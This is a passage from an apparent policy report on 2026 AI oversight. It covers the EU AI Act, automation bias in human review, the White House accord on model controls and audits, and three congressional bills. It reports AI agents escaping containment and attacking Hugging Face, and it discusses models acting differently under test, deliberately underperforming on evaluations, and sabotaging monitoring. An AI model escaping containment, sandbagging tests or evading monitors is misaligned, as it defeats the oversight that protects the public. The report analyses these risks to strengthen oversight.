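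*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), however, found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Studies of experts doing tasks close to their real jobs found much weaker bias, or none. The survey suggests that much of the measured bias comes from participants who had no incentive to check the AI's output.

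That is a fair criticism of much of this literature, but it doesn't invalidate the findings on the Commission's bankers or the radiologists, who were professionals doing familiar work. They might have tried harder if a real applicant or patient would have suffered from their mistakes, but they would also have had a queue of other cases, which could have left less time for each one.

Human review also works well in some designs. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) argues that AI-assisted social science becomes reliable when a researcher has to approve the work before it advances. Three expert reviewers graded 280 runs without knowing which setup had produced each result. A researcher's refusal to approve a flawed project counted as a success, which is a sensible way to score a safety check. But reviewers need to be able to refuse without being penalized, and in many offices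 they can't.

Explanations seem to help less than Article 14's mention of interpretation tools suggests. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical AI, reports that showing clinicians the reasons for an output does not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase their trust in wrong answers. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors, but biased suggestions removed much of the gain, and extra written reasoning from the model did not restore it.

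*Confirmation bias* (2025) may contain the most worrying result for the long run. It tested people who knew that an AI system was usually but not always right. In one of its two experiments, participants researched the question online and became more confident in the system's answer, even when it was wrong. The paper also reanalyzed earlier, more hopeful results and found that the human judges had probably done well partly because they had information the model lacked. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so a form of oversight that passes a test in 2026 could fail it two years later with the same staff.

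### The arithmetic of review

Reviewers in all these experiments saw one case at a time and had reasonable time to look at it, but people overseeing AI agents may not. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, and a monitoring program flags 0.1% of them for a person to check. At five minutes each, those 1,000 actions take about 83 hours to review, which is a day's work for about ten full-time reviewers. If the monitor flags 1% instead, the company needs over a hundred.

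Those figures cover a single day and assume each person reviews for eight hours without a break. Agents also work on weekends, so with reviewers working 40 hours a week, the company would need about 15 of them at the lower rate and about 146 at the higher one, not counting cover for holidays.

Five minutes is also little time to work out why an agent changed a line in a payment system, and doubling the review time would double the staff needed. The company will be tempted to lower the flagging rate instead, because that number is the easiest to change and the hardest for an outsider to judge.

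Suppose that 100 of the million actions are harmful and the monitor flags 90 of them. Reviewers see about ten false alarms for every real problem. If they recognize two-thirds of the flagged harmful actions, they catch 60 and miss 30, and the other ten never reach them. The company can truthfully say that people review every flagged action, even though 40 harmful actions a day get through. Many of the 60 they catch may be finished before anyone reviews them, unless the agent has to wait for a reviewer's decision.

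Human review is still useful, since catching 60 is much better than catching none, but most of the control comes from the monitor and from limits on what the agents may do. Article 14 allows for this because it requires oversight in proportion to a system's autonomy. An inspector would learn more about whether people were in control from the miss rate than from the number of reviewers.

### General-purpose models and loss of control

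The Act also regulates general-purpose models themselves, regardless of how they are used. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, one-tenth of California's threshold. The provider must test the model, including by adversarial attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. None of these duties requires a human overseer.

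A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these general duties into procedures. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply. Companies that do not sign have to show the Commission that they comply by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

The code requires signatories to always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists possible sources such as deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed. This definition is very close to the ordinary meaning of human control, and much more exact than most national policy statements.

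A signatory first describes scenarios in which people could lose control, then tests whether the model has the abilities and tendencies those scenarios would require. It compares the results with risk levels it set in advance, with a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it or hold the model back. It reports its reasoning to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. Outside evaluators must also test the model, with some exceptions. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must submit its first report within five days.

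This is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite called enforced self-regulation. Its weakness is that each company sets its own levels of acceptable risk. For hacking or biological weapons, evaluators can at least measure how much a model helps an attacker, but there is no agreed scale for how likely a model is to resist shutdown. Two companies could therefore test similar models, set different levels, and both comply.

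### What the Commission can do

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and information, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must give access, which may include source code. The Commission can also require a company to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Britain's AI Security Institute has none of these powers, and the American testing center depends on agreements.

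A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with less than €500 million in turnover. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

Before it orders a measure under the Act, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Under this procedure, promises like those Anthropic made to the US government in June 2026 could have had legal force.

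A withdrawal order covers only the European market, so a company could obey it and still run the model in America, including for its own internal work. It also cannot retrieve downloaded copies.

### The planned investigations

The Commission first used its powers in late August. It asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, says more than 30 providers received requests, though the Commission did not publish a list.

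OpenAI and Anthropic received more pointed questions in the autumn. Both companies had volunteered documents about their escaped agents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews story cited in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). A panel of independent scientists helped write the questions. The companies had to describe every instance in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The requirement to report every instance is important because in the United States each company had largely decided for itself what to count and disclose.

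On December 4 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. An investigation would not itself establish a breach.

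### Whether the Act covers research

The companies' best defense may be that the Act does not apply. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before that point. Huxiu argues that these provisions create a structural gap, because most of the Act's duties apply only once a model has been placed on the European market. The unreleased research model behind most of the damage at Hugging Face would fall into that gap.

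People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act gives this reading some support because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale and use. Including development would seem to serve little purpose if everything before release were exempt.

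Under Article 2, the exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent's attack on an actual company may not count as such testing, even though it happens in real-world conditions, because the Act defines the testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose.

The answer may differ from model to model. The exclusion covers only tests done before a model goes on the market, so it would not protect tests of a model already on sale. One of Anthropic's incidents involved Mythos 5, which went to selected customers in June. The Commission would need to know when that test took place and whether any of those customers were in the EU. For a research model that no customer ever used, the companies have the stronger argument under the current text.

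OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act, according to a Euractiv headline. A company may do that out of caution, without accepting that the law requires it. Still, a regulator learned of the case through a legal channel, which did not happen under California's law.

### Burden and control

Critics say the Act burdens developers with paperwork without putting people in control. The evidence on Article 14 supports much of the criticism about control. The law requires people who can override a system, but it sets no standard for how often they must catch its errors, and experiments suggest that many would catch fewer than half. The paperwork burden is harder to assess. The Commission conceded in its own amendments that companies were not ready, but the high-risk rules have not yet applied to anyone, so the only costs so far have been for preparation.

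On October 9, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Days later she said that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that the Commission would take all necessary steps, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

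Virkkunen's claim that the rules are adequate is more persuasive about information than about control. Within weeks of receiving its powers, the AI Office was asking questions that companies could not lawfully ignore. OpenAI and Anthropic, which received the more pointed questions, can easily handle them, though the first requests may have been a heavier burden for the smallest of the 30 or more providers that received them. But the rules did not stop OpenAI's or Anthropic's agents from escaping, and the Commission could not yet enforce them in July. The most serious escape may also have happened where the rules do not apply. If a court agrees with the companies, Virkkunen's claim will be wrong in the case that prompted it.

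Both weaknesses have fairly simple remedies. Standards bodies have until December 2027 to define effective oversight, and they could require deployers to measure it. Airport security already does this. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and supervisors see how many each screener finds. A bank could likewise plant known errors among its credit decisions. If its staff missed too many, the bank would have to slow down, retrain them or give up the software. This would bring the Act close to what Green asked for in 2022.

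Closing the research gap would take legislation. The EU could keep the exclusion for ordinary research and require containment, monitoring and incident reports only when a developer tests a highly capable model with its safeguards switched off.

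## The White House accord of September 2026: company controls and outside auditors

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, committing to monitor their most advanced models, hire outside auditors and report to their boards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, whereas the European Union can fine AI companies that neglect their legal obligations. The accord also omits a commitment to slow down, which was the main thing several of the signatories had called for 17 days earlier.

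### The proposal to slow down

On September 12 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind publicly agreed that the industry should "pace" development so that oversight, safety and security could keep up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, by Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, calls this an unusual agreement among rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI also said outside evaluators could publish their findings without the companies' editorial control, apart from limited redactions.

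The best argument for a joint slowdown is that a lab that slows down alone, for example by spending three more months testing a model, may lose customers and staff to a lab that doesn't. OpenAI's executives had reportedly cited release dates when two employees warned that monitoring during tests was too weak. The companies also needed the government's help, because antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree among themselves to hold back products.

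The White House played down the risks and replied that slowing down would help China. Nguyen, who wants more oversight, partly agrees, saying that businesses will keep trying open-weight models, most of them Chinese, however slowly American labs move. Leading open models are only four to seven months behind on Britain's cyber tests, so a two-month pause would use up part of the American lead, and a one-year pause would probably use up all of it unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

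The accord doesn't mention the pace of AI development. On the day of the signing, Trump vowed not to "stifle" the technology, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

### Four layers of control

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI, gives most of the text. Each company is to have four layers of "controls and audits":

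1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** This team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes any problems.
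3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** The auditor independently assesses the same things.
4. **An independent committee of the board.** The committee receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update standards and accepted that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

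The signed accord is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Cato, a libertarian think tank, calls it by that title. The text is one page long, followed by a page of signatures.

Five of the signatories run their companies: Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI, which belongs to SpaceX), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Amodei (Anthropic) and Sundar Pichai (Google). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for that company. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, which leaves a large gap because both develop their own models and rent out computing power on which many other companies run theirs. Meta signed, although it had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which has far more detailed requirements and is backed by a regulator.

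Banks and listed companies have long used a similar structure to catch fraud and accounting errors. Managers run the controls, a separate team checks them, auditors check both, and all three report to a board committee. This structure would suit some of the failures that had just come to light. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says the clause about hacking followed disclosures by three signatories, including Meta and Anthropic, which by then had reported four cases.

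An internal team that reviewed alarms might have overruled the on-call staff at OpenAI who let a test run continue in June. The two employees who warned about monitoring took their concern to executives, who were also responsible for releasing models on time. Under the accord, companies would also have a board committee to hear such warnings.

The committee's independence may be limited, because Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and can therefore choose the directors who sit on the committee. The accord also does not require companies to report incidents to the government, publish any of their auditors' findings or be able to shut a model down.

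### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the task force's members. The vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Pentagon; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, joined their December meeting with the companies.

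*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bessent has worked behind the scenes for some oversight, while Michael is wary of rules that could slow development or reduce competition. Clayton's job is partly to get them to agree.

The Force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day work period that would end on about February 12, 2027. At its first meeting, it asked the president's outside science advisers for a report on the risks of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the misuse of biology, and "model control and accountability", according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The last topic is the closest the Force has come to studying human control itself. The Force will also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national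 intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the Force and the six companies agreed on these:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
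| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance |

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract on December 31. The board meeting is only an aim. The Force has announced no penalty for missing a date, and it is hard to see what penalty it could impose, since the companies have no legal obligation to it.

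### What an auditor would have to examine

A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules written by others, but an auditor of AI controls has no equivalent rules. Under the December timetable, each company will write its own minimum standards a month after hiring the auditor who is supposed to check them. The auditor can report whether the company follows its standards but has little basis for saying they are too low.

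Even that limited job is substantial. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a company would notice one of its agents breaking out of a test.

The first step is to list everywhere the company runs its models, including training runs, internal tools and tests by contractors. Anthropic's monitoring had missed some tests run by outside partners, so an auditor who looked only at Anthropic's own systems could have found nothing wrong. The auditor then checks how much of the listed activity the monitoring covers.

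Next, the auditor has to find out whether the monitoring works, which probably means staging violations without warning the staff who watch for them. Even if the monitor catches all of 60 staged violations, it could still be missing about 5% of such cases (at the 95% confidence level). Showing that it misses fewer than 1% would take about 300 staged violations, all of them caught. Both figures assume that the staged violations resemble real ones, which is doubtful for a model that behaves better when its inputs look like a test.

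Finally, the auditor follows a sample of real alarms from beginning to end, checking who saw each one, how long they took to respond, whether they could stop the run, and whether the repair held. OpenAI would have failed the last check in July, when its agents were back on the internet within days of a repair.

Cloud providers already commission two kinds of audit of their security controls. In one, auditors check whether the controls are well designed on a given date. In the other, they check whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or more. The second kind is much more informative about AI because so many of the failures in 2026 involved controls that existed but did not work. If the period starts when the minimum standards take effect, a six-month audit could not finish before the end of July 2027.

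Alignment is the hardest part of the first layer to audit. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the alignment tests it promised and reported the results honestly. But nobody can yet verify a model's values, so a clean audit would not show that the model is aligned.

### Who audits, and who pays

No profession of AI auditors exists yet. Small research groups such as METR and Redwood Research understand how agents misbehave, but auditing six large companies could easily take up all their time. The big accounting firms have thousands of staff who know how to document a control, but few of them could judge whether a model could easily fool a monitor. Teams drawn from both seem likely. The US testing center also has relevant skills, but the accord gives it no role, and its independence from the White House is already in doubt.

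The accord doesn't specify who pays. Presumably each company will pay its own auditor, as companies do in finance, and that arrangement has a bad history. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts that Andersen had not exposed. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which left companies paying for their own audits but added several protections:

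- A board committee of independent directors hires the auditor and sets its pay.
- The auditor may not also keep the company's books, design its financial systems or sell it certain other services.
- The partner in charge of the audit must hand over to someone else after five years.
- Members of the audit team must wait a year before taking a top financial job at the company.
- A separate oversight board inspects the auditors and can fine or ban them. Fees on listed companies and brokers pay for it.

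The accord provides for an independent board committee to receive the auditor's reports, but does not say that the committee chooses the auditor. It includes none of the other protections. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, AI companies have in many cases paid the same reviewers for testing services and hired away their staff with better pay. An evaluator who hopes for more testing work from a company, or for a job there, has a reason to write a lenient report.

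Nguyen proposes that the companies fund an independent nonprofit, which would pay and certify evaluators. Companies would disclose the terms on which they hire reviewers, and any staff they lent to an evaluator would work under conflict-of-interest rules. This goes further than finance does, because the company would no longer pay its own auditor directly. The auditor would still have no right to enter the company's building without a law or a contract the company can't easily end.

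### What happened to the promises of 2023

The White House had tried voluntary commitments before. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised security testing "carried out in part by independent experts", ways for outsiders to report flaws, and watermarks for AI-generated images, as Fortune (2023) reported. Nine more companies signed up over the following year.

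Outside checking was also the weak point of the 2023 commitments. Michigan Public (2023) reported that, apart from an event at a hacking convention, there was no clear outline of who the third-party checkers would be or how they would be chosen. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, called the commitments "just a start", and Amodei described the accord in similar terms three years later.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed how well companies had kept these promises. It scored 16 companies on a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, giving credit for what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17% and 11 companies scoring zero.

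The 11 companies that received those zeros may still have protected their weights. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would also score zero, and there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The study is stronger evidence that, two years after the White House announced the promises, the public often could not tell whether a company had kept them. The accord could easily leave the public in the same position, since its auditors report to the board.

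The commitments still had some value. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that a practice which works voluntarily gives legislators evidence that a rule will be workable and won't backfire. California's SB 53 fits this argument because it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which many had already promised to do at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

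### How the nuclear industry polices itself

The most encouraging precedent for self-policing comes from American nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the utilities that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because they knew that another accident at any plant could turn the public and Congress against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

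INPO sends teams of specialists, including staff from other utilities, to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plants and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, which puts peer pressure on those whose plants are badly run. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. INPO doesn't publish its reports because it believes plant staff will speak more freely if the reports stay private.

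Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO spent years pressing Philadelphia Electric to fix poor management at its Peach Bottom plant, with little success. In March 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a severe report and took its criticism to the utility's board, and the company's top two executives soon left. Managers had been able to ignore INPO's advice until the regulator closed their plant.

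INPO's record therefore supports self-policing backed by a regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, keeps inspectors at the plants and can close them. The Super Intelligence Force has no comparable powers. Most utilities also had local monopolies in the 1980s, so they lost little by showing each other their problems. AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers, and may be much less willing to let a rival's engineers study their failures.

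Like nuclear companies, AI companies fear one another's accidents, because a disaster caused by one could lead to harsh rules for all. That gives careful companies a reason to pressure careless ones, and the accord's regular meetings give them a place to do it. But these meetings among executives are a weak substitute for INPO, the nuclear industry's safety body, which had a permanent staff and its own inspectors.

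### Promise or law

The administration's case for relying on promises is better than the phrase "morally binding" suggests. Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Kupor told Curi that the worst thing the government could do is write rules that assume knowledge is static. AI moved quickly enough in 2026 to make this a real danger.

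Kupor and other officials also believe that outside audits and reports to boards carry serious consequences under securities law. Once an auditor has told a board committee in writing that the monitoring doesn't work, the company can't safely tell investors that it does. Directors also risk being sued. In 2019 Delaware's highest court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, over a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman is a vice chair of the Force, can also act against companies that deceive consumers, including by breaking public promises.

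These laws mostly punish dishonesty, though, and do much less about low standards. A company that promises little and does what it promised is fairly safe, so its lawyers will want the minimum standards due in January to be vague. Shareholder suits also usually come after the harm, and they compensate investors rather than others who were harmed, such as a hospital whose systems an AI agent has broken.

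Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation, but says important questions remain open. He had been harsher about the administration's unpublished framework for testing models, complaining in the institute's *Cato’s Londoño* that it overlooked what the regulation was supposed to achieve. The accord is better in at least one respect, because anyone can read it and ask whether the companies have done what they agreed to do. For people who distrust regulators, another advantage is that companies can drop a control that proves useless without waiting for Congress.

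Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, published by Brookings, that AI labs must be made to decide in the public interest. The strongest reason is that an AI company bears only part of the harm its model causes. It may sensibly accept a risk that would be unacceptable to everyone else who could be hurt, and an audit against the company's own standards would find nothing wrong.

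To keep the industry's expertise while adding legal force, Nguyen proposes that Congress authorize a self-regulatory organization that could certify evaluators, set rules for developers, respond to incidents and enforce standards. American stockbrokers already work under such an organization, which answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The danger is regulatory capture, because the companies would help run the body that polices them. Oversight by a government agency that could reject the body's rules would reduce this danger but not remove it.

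Kupor's objection is strong against a law that fixes technical standards, but much less so against one that fixes the terms of an audit. Congress could require developers to have an independent auditor, give the auditor full access, send the report to the government and pay a penalty for obstruction, while leaving the tests to a body that can revise them every few months. Financial law already works roughly this way. A law would also cover Microsoft and Amazon, which a voluntary accord covers only if they choose to sign. Bills now before Congress would add various kinds of legal force.

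## Three bills in Congress: a regulator, release approval and resident evaluators

Three proposals before Congress in early December 2026 would legally require checks that the White House accord leaves to company promises. They are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by three House members. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ mainly in who examines a model and whether a company needs permission to release it.

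### How the bills compare

The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. In June 2026 Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a broad draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. On July 23 they and two more members from each party introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of Trahan's later revision, though she says they are still talking.

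The other two bills are newer. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published an outline on November 19 and a draft text on December 2. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to his news release carried by Targeted News Service.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) |
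| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Distinctive rule | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with testing before internal or public use |
| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an emergency power to halt models |
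| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

All three bills target frontier models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act scaled its duties to the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The SAFE AI Act would impose civil penalties for violations, and most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

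The SAFE AI Act would give important powers to the Commerce Department's existing testing center. The center has $10 million a year and no permanent director, so Congress would have to build most of the regulator as well as authorize it.

### Outside verifiers without federal standards

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, developers would have to publish model cards (documents describing what a model can do), manage risks under a written framework, undergo independent audits and report incidents. The revised bill still relies on outside verifiers but sets no binding federal safety standards, so a verifier could tell the government that a company had broken its own rules but could not check those rules against a federal minimum. The government could block a dangerous model, but this power would not cover a wide range of carelessly developed models that are not obviously dangerous.

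Some supporters consider this flexibility a strength. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification. In a statement supporting the July bill, published by Capitol Releases, he said that a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes will work, while writing perfect rules and freezing them won't.

Whether competition makes verifiers stricter or more lenient depends on who chooses and pays them. An experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally hired their own pollution auditors, gives direct evidence. For a randomly chosen group of plants, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

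A model's tendency to deceive is harder to measure than smoke, so repeating an AI audit would cost more and be less conclusive, but the incentives are similar. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes AI safety claims for still relying on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Adding one to the FRONTIER Act would probably improve the bill more than any clause about the verifiers' integrity.

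Many advocacy groups would still consider the bill too weak. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked, as a minimum requirement, that the government rather than AI companies set binding standards. The SAFE AI Act would meet this requirement, but the revised FRONTIER Act would not.

### Approval before release

The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system for advanced models, so a company could not release one until an official approved it. The other two bills would let a company that has met its duties release a model unless an official intervenes. Licensing would put the burden of proof on the company, which would have to make its case before customers depended on the model. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic complained that officials had not shown it their case.

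Hashim and colleagues overstate the similarity when they say the bill would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Companies can legally skip the June review, although officials have hinted that doing so would be unwise. A license would at least replace those hints with a legal decision that a company could challenge.

Drug regulation is the best-known example of approval before sale. The manufacturer runs the trials, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews the results, often for most of a year. An AI model could be out of date by then. Regulators also have a reason to be slow, because the public blames them for approving a harmful product but seldom notices when they delay a useful one. AI licensing would therefore need a short deadline for review and a rule for what happens when officials miss it.

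Release approval would also need a rule for updates. Developers change their models often, and an update can add an ability the first version lacked. Requiring approval for every change would overwhelm the regulator, but if updates needed no approval, a company could get a weak model approved and improve it afterward.

Relying on outside verifiers is also risky if officials lack the expertise to know when a favorable report is wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration must approve every new airliner, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work because it lacks the staff. It approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 without fully understanding a new flight-control system, and two crashes killed 346 people. A House committee later faulted the agency's oversight of the work it had delegated. The MONITOR Act's verifiers would at least work outside the developer, but officials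 would still need to be able to judge their reports.

Licensing at release also comes as late as the June review. OpenAI would not have needed a license for the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and called for the law to require them everywhere. These monitors could see a model long before anyone asked to release it.

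### Evaluators inside the company

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company used it internally or released it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

Testing before internal use is the bill's most important advance for human control. Companies increasingly use their newest models to write code and run experiments, often with wide access to company systems. A model that sabotaged its developer's monitoring in the months before release could do serious harm without reaching a customer.

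The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face could seek compensation from the developer. Under ordinary negligence law, the victim would usually have to prove that the developer was careless, which is difficult when the evidence is in the developer's logs. If the new rule depends only on what the model did, as that description suggests, the victim would avoid most of this difficulty.

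Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harms that no regulator has thought of. It works less well for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns. Congress faced this problem with nuclear power in 1957. Under the Price-Anderson Act and its amendments, reactor operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a major accident, and in return the law caps what they owe. AI developers might ask for a similar cap, which would weaken their incentive to prevent harm.

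The most novel clause would let the testing center require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model, such as computing power. The center could also make them keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which models build their successors without people.

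Limits on computing power are easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because an inspector can count chips before training starts. But if the center lets a company triple its training computation each year, and better methods make each unit of computation three times as productive over the same year, the company could put nine times as much effective computation into its next model without breaking the limit. A limit on capabilities avoids this problem, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists, and a model might deliberately do badly on the test. A workable rule would probably need both, with computing limits to slow training and capability tests to decide whether the next run may begin.

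The 18-month delay is the draft's largest weakness. If the cyber tasks that models can complete keep doubling in length about every five months, as the British institute's figures suggest, they will grow about twelvefold before most of the law takes effect. The commerce secretary would, however, get the emergency power almost immediately. Congress could also start incident reporting early, because state laws already require developers to prepare for it.

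### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) also proposes placing examiners inside AI companies, an approach modeled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. The nuclear program is the closest precedent for the SAFE AI Act. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission first authorized resident inspectors in 1977. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, it expanded the program until each plant had at least two full-time inspectors who lived nearby.

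A resident inspector might start the day by reading the control room's overnight logs and attending the plant's morning meeting. The inspector might then watch a pump test, check whether a broken valve is on the repair list, and ask an operator about an alarm. Federal rules require the company to give the inspector an office and the same immediate access as a regular employee. Employees may not warn one another that the inspector is coming, since people behave better when they expect a visit.

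Resident inspectors can't normally order a reactor to shut down. They call their regional office, which can send specialists, and the commission can issue the order. The commission grades most findings by their importance to safety and publishes its inspection reports, except on security matters. Inspectors have influence mainly because they learn about a problem the same day and can bring in someone with more power.

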